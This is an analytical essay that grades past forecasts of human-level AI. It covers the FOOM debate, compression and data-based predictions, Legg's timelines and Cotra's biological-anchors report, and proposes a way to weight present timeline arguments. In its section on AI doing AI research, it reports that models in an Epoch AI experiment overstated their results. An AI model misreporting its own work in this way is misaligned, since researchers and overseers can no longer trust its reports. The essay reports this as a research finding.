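Yudkowsky was right that hand-built knowledge would not lead to general AI. Hanson predicted that programs would be able to use Cyc long before they could use ordinary human writing, and the reverse happened. But the programs that succeeded learned from an enormous amount of human writing, so Hanson was right that they would need a lot of content.

Hanson did much better on computing power and organization. In 2011 he wrote that AI succeeds when hardware becomes cheap enough "to implement old methods more vigorously", and AlexNet did almost exactly that the following year. Progress then came from large companies with huge budgets. Most adopted the transformer, and they could copy each other's new methods within months or train models on each other's outputs.

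The evidence is mixed on Yudkowsky's view that a few big insights matter more than many small ones. Two changes accounted for most of the efficiency gain that Gundlach and colleagues measured, which seems to support him, but much of the benefit from both changes depended on very large training runs.

He had also listed outcomes that his theory allowed or ruled out. One that he allowed, but thought unlikely, was a program that does many tasks well, uses huge amounts of hardware and can't redesign itself. Its programmers would push it fairly smoothly towards average human ability. He said this outcome would count against him to some degree. It describes the years from 2010 to 2026 quite well.

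| Link | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-built knowledge will not produce general AI (Yudkowsky) | Held | General learning methods overtook it |
| Progress needs deep insight more than computing power (Yudkowsky) | Failed | The best methods needed enormous training runs |
| Different designs keep AIs from sharing improvements (Yudkowsky) | Failed | Developers settled on similar designs and copied one another |
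| Programs can use Cyc before they can use ordinary writing (Hanson) | Failed | Language models learned from ordinary writing |
| AI needs a large stock of human content (Hanson) | Held | Developers train the leading models on it |
| Progress comes from many small improvements (Hanson) | Held in part | There were many, but a few changes contributed most of the measured gain |
| Emulation is slightly more likely to come first (Hanson) | Not yet testable | Neither has fully arrived, but AI is far ahead |
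| An early AI has little hardware for extra copies (Shulman and Sandberg) | Not yet testable | No human-level AI exists, but current models take far less computing to run than to train |
| A self-improving AI becomes far superhuman within two years (Yudkowsky) | Not yet testable | No AI yet carries out the whole cycle by itself |

### Who did better in the debate

The detailed 2023 retrospective *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* compares how much later events would have surprised each debater's followers. It favors Yudkowsky on Cyc and emulation, and Hanson on computing power and the sharing of knowledge and methods. Overall, it concludes that Hanson "probably does a little better", though Yudkowsky thinks that he, not Hanson, did better.

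Part of the disagreement is over what counts as sharing. The retrospective notes that developers can adapt a language model to handle images, and can sometimes merge two networks by averaging their parameters. Commenters replied that averaging usually works only if the networks began their training together, and that most developers still train new models from scratch. Both descriptions are accurate. Companies easily adopt each other's methods, but the knowledge inside a network spreads mainly when someone trains another network on its outputs.

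Another dispute is about computing power. One commenter imagined sending either modern chips or modern research papers back to 2008 and thought the papers would have helped more. This comparison is hard to judge because researchers wrote those papers after running experiments on faster chips.

Yudkowsky's best evidence was AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 DeepMind program that learned to play Go at a superhuman level without training on human games. He took this as a sign that AI could do without accumulated human knowledge. Hanson called it weak evidence because he had always allowed for fast progress in narrow tools. DeepMind's later StarCraft program started from human games, and language models depend on human writing even more. Reinforcement learning has since taken models beyond their human examples in mathematics and programming, so Yudkowsky's view looks stronger now than it did in 2023, at least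 where a computer can check the answers.

Yudkowsky has also claimed that GPT-3 proved him right, because a simple design worked across many subjects. The retrospective reports finding no clear prediction of this in the debate. He did argue that a machine able to do biology research as people do could also learn many other jobs, but this is a claim about breadth, and a complicated design could be equally broad.

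### AI doing AI research

None of this shows whether AI can improve itself, but researchers can now test parts of that link. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) that most of the people he meets at leading laboratories now "code entirely through AI systems" and increasingly have AI write the tests and check the code too. This is one person's impression, and his company sells such systems, but it fits OpenAI's account of its own work.

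Writing code is only part of research. Suppose it takes up 40% of a project and AI makes it ten times as fast. The project then takes 0.6 + 0.04 = 0.64 of the original time, so it is only about 1.6 times as fast. Under Amdahl's law, the parts that are not sped up limit how much faster the whole can go. In a reply to a reader of Import AI, Clark conceded that the law might apply here. He was very confident that AI would keep improving at engineering but found little evidence that it could produce the rare insights that change a field.

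Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* breaks the work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks and rates from 0 to 5 how far current systems automate each. A list like this can show which tasks still delay the rest. However, the ratings are the staff's judgements, and they don't measure how much automation speeds up research.

Two experiments in 2026 tested the more creative part. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published in October, Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method that matched a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method, so their scores are weak evidence of an ability to invent.

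In July, Kirgis and colleagues published *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, which gave AI agents two research questions that human researchers had answered but not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but those researchers rejected both results. A post on the same subject, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, explains that this kind of test matters because most tests of AI research use narrow tasks with easily checked answers, and agents do much better on those.

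The experiments are small, and each covers only a few models and problems. AI has produced important new ideas in mathematics, so models can be original. They seem to have more trouble choosing promising experiments and judging unclear results, and a self-improving program would need to do both.

### What would settle the question

In a post for Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill argue that the debate about an intelligence explosion rests on weaker data than most people realize, and that experiments are the best way to get better data. Ordinary progress is hard to interpret because laboratories buy more chips while adopting better AI tools. AI's abilities have recently improved faster, which could be due to the chips, the tools, or new kinds of training.

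Three results together would confirm that an AI can improve itself:

- Without human ideas, it finds training methods about as good as the best researchers' on problems it has not seen.
- A successor trained with those methods is better at finding the next ones.
- The gains keep coming at least as fast over several rounds, with the same amount of computing power for training and experiments.

To confirm Yudkowsky's full forecast, one AI would also have to pull far ahead of its rivals within about two years.

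The failures of 2026 can't refute the link, because Yudkowsky expected little from a program below the threshold. But without a fixed threshold, a defender could excuse any failure by saying the program was still too weak. Yudkowsky expected the process to be under way by the time an AI is slightly more capable than people and can write its own textbook on AI theory, which sets an upper limit. If AI reaches that level and does nearly all the research at a leading laboratory for two years, but progress with a fixed amount of computing power does not speed up, his link has failed. If research speeds up only as fast as the laboratory adds chips, the result would favour the gradual, hardware-limited rise that Shulman and Sandberg described.

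## Forecasts based on learning from data

Hanson thought programs would be able to use Cyc before they could use ordinary writing. A few researchers had already proposed letting programs learn directly from ordinary writing. Of the six kinds of mechanism, theirs is the closest to what happened, but hardly any of them said when it would produce human-level AI.

### What a predictor has to know

A predictor is given the sentence "Anna left the ice cream on the radiator, and an hour later it had ___" and assigns "melted" a probability p. If the next word is "melted", the predictor's loss is log₂(1/p) bits, which shrinks as p rises.

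| What the predictor knows | Probability of "melted" | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so 50,000 words are equally likely | 1 in 50,000 | 15.6 bits |
| Which words often follow "it had" | 1 in 1,000 | 10 bits |
| What happens to ice cream on a radiator | 1 in 2 | 1 bit |

Knowing about ice cream saves nine bits. Knowing arithmetic, geography or how an offended person replies helps predict other sentences, so a program that keeps lowering the average number of bits it needs to encode varied text must eventually learn some of each. This average is the loss in the scaling laws.

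The same number also measures how well the predictor compresses text. If the sender and receiver run the same predictor, the sender only has to transmit enough information to identify each actual word among the predictions. The length of the compressed file is almost exactly the sum of the predictor's log losses on each word.

Most of the savings in compressing a text, however, come from spelling and grammar. If knowledge of the world matters for one word in 50 and saves nine bits each time, it saves an average of 0.18 bits per word, or about 0.03 bits per character. A program that understands a text may compress it only a few per cent better than one that doesn't, so it is hard to tell from the size of the compressed file whether a program understood the text.

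### Mahoney's case for compression

A computer scientist at the Florida Institute of Technology turned this connection into a proposed test. Mahoney (1999), in *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence*, argued that compressing text as well as possible is at least as hard as passing the Turing test. Suppose a machine knows how likely every string of text is in human conversation. It can then work out how likely each answer is to follow a judge's question:

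P(answer | question) = P(question followed by answer) ÷ P(question)

If it picks answers with these probabilities, it will reply as people do.

*Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark* (Mahoney, 2009) responds to the objection that people are intelligent but can't compress files. It argues that people do the hard part easily, since they know that "roses are red" is more likely than "roses are rod", and struggle only with turning exact probabilities into codes, which is easy for a computer.

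The threshold came from Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who had asked people to guess a text one letter at a time. Teahan and Cleary (1996) say he used 100 samples from a single biography of Thomas Jefferson, and report doubts about whether that was enough. Shannon could not work out people's exact probabilities from the number of guesses they needed, so he could only place the entropy between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. In 1999 the best of the seven programs that Mahoney tested needed 1.86 bits per character on *Alice in Wonderland* and 1.94 on a Thomas Hardy novel.

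Mahoney also scrambled the novel by swapping letters within words, whole words, or phrases. This generally worsened compression more for the better compressors, which suggests they had been using some of the novel's grammar and meaning.

Around the same time, Mahoney estimated how much text a program would need. In *The Cost of Natural Language Modeling*, a web page about his doctoral research, he plotted the size of more than 30 language models against their performance and extended the trend to Shannon's range. He concluded that 10⁸ to 10¹⁰ characters of training text would be enough and that the AI problem was "close to being solved", but he gave no year. The amount seemed reasonable because a person who spends several hours a day reading, writing and talking processes about 10⁹ characters of language, or a gigabyte, in a lifetime.

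### The Hutter Prize

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter made a more general argument in 2000, when he described an ideal agent called AIXI. It considers every program that could have produced its observations, gives shorter programs more weight, and uses them to predict the results of its actions. It then chooses the actions it expects to bring the most reward. The theory treats intelligence as mostly prediction, though no computer can run AIXI exactly.

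In 2006 Hutter began paying people to compress 100 megabytes of Wikipedia. According to the Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, the starting record was 1.466 bits per character, and Alexander Rhatushnyak had lowered it to 1.319 by May 2007. Baldrson then wrote on Slashdot, in *Text Compressor 1% Away From AI Threshold*, that the next winner would probably reach human performance. Rhatushnyak got below 1.3 in 2009 and reached 1.225 in 2017. Since 2020 contestants have compressed a gigabyte instead, and by September 2024 they had shrunk it to 0.89 bits per character.

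None of these programs can hold a conversation. The Hutter Prize's FAQ, *Human Knowledge Compression Contest*, suggests most people would agree that a compressor that exceeds human performance is general AI. It also says that compressors have already beaten Shannon's upper estimate "by far". One way to reconcile the two statements is to set the human level at his lower estimate of 0.6 bits per character, which would mean compressing the gigabyte to 75 megabytes. But Shannon's subjects guessed plain letters in a biography, while about a quarter of the Wikipedia file is tables, links and formatting code. Mahoney acknowledged that nobody had measured how well people could predict this file.

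Later experiments also count against the threshold. In 2022 Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that people were worse than even a small version of GPT-3 at guessing the next token of web text. Mahoney could answer that people's knowledge shows in what they say and that guessing games measure it badly, but if so, guessing games can't be used to set the threshold either.

Size also explains why the prize did not lead to modern AI. To stop contestants from hiding the text inside their programs, Hutter counts the size of the program along with the compressed file. He also limits them to one processor core and about ten gigabytes of memory, without graphics chips. *The Hutter Prize*, an episode of the podcast CoRecursive, mentions a language model that beats every record but doesn't win because the model counts as part of the entry. *Towards a Better Hutter Prize* calculates that a model one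 terabyte larger that saved 0.01 bits per byte would have to compress about 800 terabytes of text to offset its added size. The essay concludes that in 20 years the prize has had almost no visible influence on mainstream AI.

Hutter set the limits to reward new ideas rather than the biggest computer, and he hoped that someone would later give a winning method a thousand times the resources. This assumes that the best method on a small machine will also be the best on a large one. But Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale. In Mahoney's own contest, which has looser limits, a transformer-based program running on a graphics chip reached the top of the rankings.

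### A billion words

Banko and Brill (2001), researchers at Microsoft, tested the value of data more directly in *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*. They noted that most language researchers still trained and compared their programs on a million words or less. They chose the task of deciding which of several easily confused words, such as "principal" and "principle", belongs in a sentence. As with predicting text, nobody has to label the examples for this task.

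Banko and Brill trained several standard learning methods on steadily larger samples, up to a billion words. Accuracy was still rising at the largest size. Each method improved more between a million words and a billion than the gap between the best and worst methods at a million. They suggested that the field should reconsider how it divided its money between inventing methods and collecting text.

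In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009), Google researchers Alon Halevy, Peter Norvig and Fernando Pereira argued that simple models with a lot of data beat elaborate models with less. They thought speech recognition and translation had advanced quickly because people transcribe speech and translate documents as part of their ordinary work, so examples to learn from already exist. Google had published counts of sequences of up to five words, taken from a trillion words of web text.

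Mahoney disagreed with this approach. He kept his test file to a gigabyte partly because, with as much text as Google had, a program could judge a sentence by counting how often it occurs, without learning any grammar or facts, whereas people can judge sentences they have never seen.

Mahoney was right about counting. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 3 × 10²³ five-word sequences, so even a trillion words of text can contain only a tiny fraction of them. A program that only counts sequences learns nothing about kittens from "the cat chased the mouse". A neural network stores words as lists of numbers, with similar values for similar words, so it can apply what it learned about cats to kittens. But Mahoney was wrong to expect that limiting the amount of text would lead to this better method. Developers arrived at it by giving networks far more text than he had allowed.

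His upper limit was 10¹⁰ characters. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020 on about 300 billion tokens, or roughly 1.2 × 10¹² characters at four characters per token, about 120 times his limit. Meta trained its Llama 3 models in 2024 on more than 15 trillion tokens, about 6,000 times his limit. GPT-3 also exceeded the memory estimate he had cited, Alan Turing's guess that AI would take 10⁹ bits. Its 175 billion parameters take up 2.8 × 10¹² bits at 16 bits each. People learn a language from about a gigabyte of data, so a method that needs no more may exist, but nobody has found one.

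### Legg's dates

Shane Legg, who worked on AIXI with Hutter and co-founded DeepMind in 2010, did give dates. On his blog he traced his prediction back to 1999, and in about 2009 he turned it into a probability distribution. At the end of 2011 he kept it as "a log-normal distribution with a mean of 2028 and a mode of 2025", provided that nothing like a nuclear war intervened. The mode is the most likely year, and the mean is later because a log-normal distribution has a long tail of later dates.

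Earlier in 2011, in one of Kruel's interviews, Legg had given a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. A log-normal curve with his mean and mode, counted from the end of 2011, instead reaches 10% in about 2021, 50% in about 2027 and 90% in about 2036. An auditor should record both forecasts, because if human-level AI still hasn't arrived by 2040, that will be strong evidence against the curve but fairly weak evidence against the interview answers.

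In October 2023 Legg explained his reasoning to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*. After reading Kurzweil's 1999 book, he came to believe that computing power and the quantity of data would grow exponentially for decades. Algorithms that could use more of both would become more valuable, so people would look for them and probably find them. Better algorithms would make data and computing worth more, which would attract investment. He expected that during the 2020s it would become possible to train a program on much more data than a person experiences in a lifetime, and that this would eventually lead to human-level AI.

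Legg's description is impressive, but he gave it after much of what it describes had happened. He also told Patel that he formed these beliefs around 2001, two years later than the blog's date. The part about prediction has better support from the time, because his 2008 thesis proposed measuring a machine's intelligence by how well it compresses text or fills in missing words.

The lifetime threshold is hard to grade because Legg did not say what counts as experience. If experience means language, and a lifetime of language is a gigabyte, then Banko and Brill's billion words, at about six gigabytes, had already passed the threshold in 2001. The result was only a program that was better at choosing between similar words. If experience includes everything a person sees and hears, the threshold is much higher, and whether a language model has reached it depends on how one counts the detail in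 a visual scene.

Legg also predicted in 2011 that an "impressive proto-AGI" would appear within eight years. It would learn basic vision, hearing, movement and language rather than having them programmed in, and would solve simple new problems. By the end of 2019 researchers had separate programs with each of these abilities. In 2022 DeepMind introduced Gato, a single network that captioned images, chatted, played video games and moved a robot arm, but had no hearing.

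Legg's date has hardly moved since. In 2023 he still gave a 50% chance by 2028. In Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), he estimated that "minimal AGI", a system that can do the intellectual tasks people typically can, was probably about two years away. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that he expects "full AGI", which would match even the most exceptional human thinkers, three to six years after minimal AGI. In 2011 he had called "human level" rather vague, so a grader who uses his later definition should say so.

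Legg has changed his proposed mechanism more than his predicted date. He now says that larger models and more data won't be enough, and that systems need new designs to keep learning after training. He has also proposed a useful test. A system must first match typical human performance on a large set of tasks. A team then gets a month or two to find any intellectual task that people can typically do and the system can't. The models of December 2026 would fail, since testers easily find ordinary office work that the models do badly.

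### Kapor's bet against Kurzweil

Mahoney and Hutter both assumed that a program could learn everything it needed from text. Mahoney called this an open question but was inclined to believe it. He noted that a blind person can say the sky is blue after hearing it from others, and he could not think of a written test for knowledge that people gain only through their senses, such as how to swim. Hutter's contest page cites Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind and became a writer. But Keller had a human body and learned her first words through touch, which weakens the example.

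Mitchell Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus, bet Kurzweil in 2002 that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. Kapor argued that people understand one another through having bodies, emotions and a life among other people, and that much of what they know was never written down. He allowed that a machine might get a perfect score on a college entrance exam or win a television quiz, but argued that a determined judge would expose it by asking about experiences it had never had.

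The evidence so far goes mostly against Kapor's argument and Dreyfus's similar one. Language models write convincingly about grief, embarrassment and sore feet without having bodies. In a 2025 study by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, each judge chatted for five minutes with a person and a program, then had to say which was the person. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a particular kind of person, judges picked it over the real person 73% of the time. The model had learned about human experience only from its training text, which Kapor had claimed would not be enough.

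The bet's terms are much stricter than that study's. Three judges interview the machine and three human volunteers by text, and each judge spends two hours with each of the four candidates. At least two judges must take the machine for a human. The judges also rank the candidates by how human they seem, and the machine's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the volunteers. Even a machine that nobody could tell from a person would meet the ranking rule only somewhat more than half the time, so Kurzweil might need more than one attempt.

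In two hours, a skilled judge can return to earlier answers, teach the candidate a new game, or notice that it knows too much. Developers also train their products to say that they are AI, so somebody would have to prepare a model specially for the test. It seems possible to overcome both obstacles by 2029. Kapor's reason for expecting to win now looks weak, but he could still win if nobody organizes the test or if a machine narrowly fails it.

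### Grades for the data forecasts

| Link | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to predict text produces broad knowledge (Mahoney, Hutter) | Held | Developers build the leading models this way |
| A program that predicts text as well as people do has human-level intelligence (Mahoney) | Failed | Language models passed people at guessing text years ago |
| 10⁸ to 10¹⁰ characters of text are enough (Mahoney) | Failed | The leading models use thousands of times more |
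| A method that wins on a small computer will win on a large one (Hutter) | Failed | The best methods show their advantage at scale |
| More data matters more than the choice of method (Banko and Brill, Halevy and colleagues) | Held in part | Data was essential, but simple counting could not use it well |
| Growing data and computing reward methods that can use both (Legg, as recalled in 2023) | Held | The transformer spread for this reason |
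| A proto-AGI by the end of 2019 (Legg) | Held in part | It came about three years late and lacked hearing |
| Even chance of human-level AI by 2028 (Legg) | Not yet testable | The date has not arrived |
| No machine passes the Turing test by 2029 (Kapor) | Not yet testable | Short tests count against his reasons, but nobody has met the bet's terms |

These forecasters mostly did not foresee that models would be trained further after learning to predict text. A model that has only learned to predict text may continue a question with more questions, since lists of questions are common online. Developers make it answer by rewarding the replies that people prefer, and later by rewarding correct solutions. Mahoney did warn that fitting a language model to a particular purpose was a separate problem. Legg came closest to foreseeing this training, because AIXI adds search and reward to a predictor.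 In 2023, a year before the first reasoning models, he told Patel that language models would need search to go beyond their training data.

### Why so few people used this mechanism

Until about 2019, programs that learned from text gave little reason for excitement. A program that had counted billions of word sequences still wrote nonsense after a sentence or two, and better prediction mainly reduced errors in speech recognition. The people who knew most about learning from text worked on such products and seldom discussed human-level AI. Halevy and his co-authors, for example, wrote about translation and web search.

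Data also lacked a natural threshold. Moravec could compare a computer with a brain, but nobody knew how much text a machine would need to match a human mind. Mahoney's estimate of 10⁸ to 10¹⁰ characters depended on Shannon's range for how well humans predict text. Compressors reached the upper end of Shannon's range in 2009, but they could still only compress files.

Others found the link between compression and intelligence unconvincing. In an online discussion of the new prize, Rudiak-Gould (2006) doubted that it would inspire progress in AI. He pointed out that a compressed record of physics experiments might contain a few kilobytes of theory and terabytes of random noise, so understanding the physics would save almost no space. He was right about the prize. Text has the same problem to a lesser degree, since knowledge of the world accounts for a small part of the file. But training can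 still reward that part, because after a network has learned spelling and grammar, it can reduce its errors further only by learning more about what the text describes.

The usual collections of AI forecasts make descriptions of the mechanism look even rarer than they were, because their compilers searched for dated predictions. Such a search finds Legg but misses Mahoney, Hutter, and Banko and Brill, who described much of the mechanism but never named a year.

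## Comparing the mechanisms and weighting present timeline arguments

Hardly anyone who foresaw learning from data gave a date, and most who did give dates relied on other drivers. An auditor can compare the mechanisms to check whether the ones that worked had something in common that readers could look for in a forecast made today.

The table covers 66 graded claims, with grades listed in the order held / held in part / failed / not yet testable. Vinge's claims are in the computing power row. The last row contains the critics' claims, including Hanson's about self-improvement and Horgan's about the neural code. Horgan was right that neuroscientists were far from finding the code but wrong that AI had to wait for it.

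| Mechanism | Driver measured at the time? | Basis of the threshold | Necessary links | Other routes allowed? | Grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Yes, in operations per dollar | Estimates of the brain's speed | 3 (Moravec) to 6 (Vinge) | Yes | 8 / 4 / 3 / 4 |
| Principles of the brain | No | Knowing the brain's learning rules and structure | 4 (Bostrom) | By Bostrom only | 2 / 2 / 3 / 0 |
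| Copying a brain | Yes, in scanning and computing | A workshop poll on the detail needed | 4 (the 2008 roadmap) | No | 0 / 3 / 1 / 1 |
| Hand-built knowledge | Yes, in facts entered | Counts of encyclopedia articles and memories | 3 (Lenat and Feigenbaum) | No | 1 / 0 / 3 / 1 |
| Nanotechnology | No | A working assembler | 4 (Bostrom's 1998 post) | Not in that post | 0 / 1 / 2 / 3 |
| Self-improving programs | No | Judgement about when a program can improve itself | 6 (Yudkowsky) | No | 1 / 0 / 2 / 2 |
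| Learning from data | Yes, in words or characters | How well people guess text | 3 (Mahoney) | No | 2 / 2 / 3 / 1 |
| Critics | No | Usually a missing ability | 1 to 3 | By Hanson and McCarthy | 3 / 2 / 3 / 3 |

The number of necessary links depends on how finely an auditor splits an argument, so a difference of one or two means little.

### What the successful mechanisms had in common

Of the seven drivers, only computing power and data contributed heavily to AI progress for most of the period from 2010 to 2026. Forecasters had measured both. They had also measured the number of facts in Cyc and the progress of brain scanning, which contributed almost nothing. None of the three unmeasured drivers contributed much before 2026.

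This pattern could easily be a coincidence. Four of the seven mechanisms had measured drivers, so if measurement had nothing to do with success, both successes would still fall among those four 29% of the time (6 of the 21 possible pairs).

Computing power and text also differed from Cyc's facts and brain scans in how they grew. People bought graphics chips to play games and wrote web pages for one another, so AI researchers got both cheaply, and companies could later pay for more. Lenat had to pay people to write nearly every fact in Cyc. This difference seems a better explanation than measurement alone, but such explanations are easy to find once the outcome is known.

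No numerical threshold for human-level AI has proved correct so far, even where the forecaster chose the right driver. A million concepts, ten billion characters of text and human-level text prediction all turned out not to be enough. Moravec's threshold of 10¹⁴ operations a second remains untested.

The number of necessary links was not clearly related to whether a mechanism succeeded. Lenat's mechanism needed only three, as did Moravec's and Mahoney's. Having other routes didn't make a mechanism more likely to succeed either, but it limited the damage when a mechanism failed, as it did for Bostrom when nobody built an assembler.

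### Two checks on the comparison

For a rough comparison, an auditor can give each claim one point if it held, half a point if it partly held and none if it failed, then average over the testable claims. This average describes a group's record but doesn't grade a mechanism, because a mechanism fails if any necessary link fails.

Moravec made eight of the claims about computing power, so the first check removes them. The second check reads "human-level" more strictly, to mean that a machine can do all of a person's intellectual work reliably and without supervision. Evidence from today's models can't settle what such a machine would need, so nine grades change to "not yet testable", including those for the claims that AI needs a body or the neural code, which were previously graded as failed.

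| Group | All claims | Without Moravec | Stricter "human-level" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 67% | 72% | 69% |
| Principles of the brain | 43% | 43% | 17% |
| Copying a brain | 38% | 38% | 38% |
| Hand-built knowledge | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Nanotechnology | 17% | 17% | 17% |
| Self-improving programs | 33% | 33% | 50% |
| Learning from data | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| Critics | 50% | 50% | 67% |

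Computing power still ranks first without Moravec, but this check is weaker than it looks because Vinge took his hardware trend from Moravec's book and Bostrom borrowed the figure of 10¹⁴. If an auditor removes them too, the only testable claim left is Kurzweil's price forecast, which failed. What happened after 2010 is evidence that computing power drove progress, regardless of who predicted it, but the evidence that people who reason from computing power forecast well comes largely from Moravec and his readers.

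The stricter reading helps the critics because it changes two of their failures to undecided. Anyone who uses it to defend a sceptic should also accept that it leaves most claims about the brain's principles undecided.

The sample is also small, and the forecasts are not independent. Many of the forecasters knew one another, and several changed their minds after reading the others. The forecasts can also be checked against only one history of AI. If nobody had wanted realistic video games, neural networks might have revived years later, and Moravec's expectation that cheap hardware would be enough to start serious work would look less impressive.

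### A procedure for weighting arguments

Evidence of this quality justifies small adjustments to the weight of a present argument. The steps below use one multiplier for each argument, because a separate multiplier for every link would soon produce extreme weights from weak evidence.

1. Restate the forecasts so that they concern the same event. An AI that can do AI research might arrive years before one that can do every job.
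2. Split each argument into its driver, growth rate, threshold, conversion step and delay.
3. Match each link to the most similar graded claim, and leave it unmatched if nothing is similar.
4. Start from the weight the argument deserves on other evidence. Multiply by 1.5 if the driver is measured and the matching driver and conversion links mostly held, by 2/3 if the matching links mostly failed, and by 1 in all other cases.
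5. If the threshold is a guess, spread the argument's dates more widely and leave its weight alone.
6. Put arguments that use the same data into one group with a single weight.
7. Rescale the weights to add up to 100% and combine the forecasts as a mixture.

The multiplier of 1.5 is a judgement, but the calculation about pairs gives an upper limit. If only measured drivers could succeed, the chance that both successes would be measured drivers is 100%, compared with 29% if measurement were irrelevant. The observed pattern therefore favours the first hypothesis by at most 1 ÷ 0.29, or about 3.5 to 1. The actual support is considerably weaker, because the sample is tangled and the search for patterns came after the outcomes were known.

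In a mixture, each argument contributes its probabilities in proportion to its weight:

chance by year t = w₁ × F₁(t) + w₂ × F₂(t) + w₃ × F₃(t)

Here F is the probability, under one argument, that AI arrives by the start of year t, and w is that argument's weight. The combined median is the year when the total reaches 50%.

### An invented example

Suppose three people forecast when the same kind of AI will arrive. A chip analyst extends the trend in training compute. A programmer expects AI to take over AI research. A neuroscientist thinks this AI can't be built until there is a theory of the brain.

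| By the start of | Analyst | Programmer | Neuroscientist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 20% | 45% | 5% |
| 2035 | 50% | 60% | 10% |
| 2040 | 75% | 70% | 20% |
| 2045 | 85% | 75% | 35% |
| 2050 | 90% | 80% | 50% |

With equal weights, the combined chance is 40% by 2035 and 55% by 2040. A straight line between those points crosses 50% in 2038.

The analyst's forecast gets a multiplier of 1.5 because its driver resembles one that held. The neuroscientist's gets 2/3 because its driver resembles one that failed. The programmer's keeps a multiplier of 1 because its most important link is untested. Applying each multiplier twice doubles the adjustment, which gives 2.25 for the analyst, 4/9 for the neuroscientist and 1 for the programmer.

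| Weighting | Analyst | Programmer | Neuroscientist | Median | Chance by 2030 | Chance of no AI by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 33% | 33% | 33% | 2038 | 23% | 27% |
| Audit-based | 47% | 32% | 21% | 2036 | 25% | 22% |
| Doubled adjustment | 61% | 27% | 12% | 2035 | 25% | 18% |

The audit-based weights bring the median forward by a little under two years, and doubling the adjustment brings it forward by another year. The chance of AI by 2030 hardly changes, because most of it comes from the programmer's forecast. Someone deciding whether to prepare for AI by 2030 would learn more from examining the programmer's case than from arguing about the multipliers.

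The average of the three medians is about 2039, which happens to be close. But a single date would not show the substantial chances that AI arrives before 2030 or after 2050.

### Cotra's brain-based report

In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety work, Cotra forecast "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* summarizes how she estimated the computation needed to train it with 2020 methods.

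Ajeya Cotra began with an estimate of about 10¹⁵ operations a second for the brain and raised it to 10¹⁶ because she assumed AI would be less efficient. A network of that size might have 10¹⁵ parameters. She then used scaling laws to estimate the computation needed to train it, which depends on how long it takes to find out whether an action worked. She also made three other estimates based on biology.

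| Basis | Training compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Brain-sized network, feedback within minutes | 10³⁰ | 20% |
| Brain-sized network, feedback within hours | 10³³ | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, feedback after years | 10³⁶ | 15% |
| What a human brain does while growing up | 10²⁴ | 5% |
| What all animal brains did during evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| A network with as many parameters as the genome | 10³³ | 10% |

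Cotra projected how computing prices would fall, spending would grow and methods would improve, to estimate when a developer could afford each amount of computation. This gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander's 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, revisits Cotra's report and finds that she was close on spending and chip prices but far too low on algorithmic progress. She expected methods to become about 30% more efficient each year, but the later estimate was 200%, which means efficiency tripled annually. Total effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, compared with the 3.6-fold she had expected.

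A simplified version of her model shows the effect. The largest training runs of 2020 used about 10²³ operations, so reaching her middle estimate of 10³³ requires an increase of ten orders of magnitude.

| Assumed growth in effective compute | Years needed | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6-fold a year, as Cotra expected | 18.0 | 2038 |
| 8.3-fold, with only algorithmic progress corrected | 10.9 | 2031 |
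| 10.7-fold, with every input corrected | 9.7 | 2030 |

Her own median was later than 2038, partly because she expected spending to grow more slowly after 2025 and partly because some of her estimates were far above 10³³. In 2023, the AI forecaster Tom Davidson added AI's help with research to the model, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. John Crox put newer figures into Davidson's version in 2025 and got 2030.

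Cotra took her rate of algorithmic progress mainly from a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold in seven years, halving every 16 months. She assumed a slower halving time of two to three years because nobody could yet practise on transformative AI directly. Later research found that methods improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet had become an easy task. Cotra had written that she spent less time on this input than on any other, and the blogger Nostalgebraist had pointed to it as a weakness.

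The usual checks on a forecast can miss an error like this. Alexander had tried different weights, a lower limit on spending, slower economic growth and new halving times, but the median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, thought the model was overconfident because it used single values for important inputs such as algorithmic progress. A range for that input would have put more probability on early dates.

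A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggested another explanation, that social pressure had largely settled the answer in advance. If so, even with a correct figure for algorithmic progress, other inputs would have been changed to keep the date respectable. Nobody can test this now, but a forecaster can reduce the suspicion by publishing the inputs before calculating the result.

Agreement on 2030 is weaker support for the corrected model than it seems. The threefold gain in efficiency comes from estimates ranging from 2× to 50×, and Ho's best guess was 10×. At 10×, effective compute grows 36-fold a year and passes 10³³ in about 2026. But in December 2026, AI models can't yet do a person's job in general. So either methods improved more slowly than Ho's best guess, or the threshold is too low, or more compute doesn't improve ability as the corrected model assumes.

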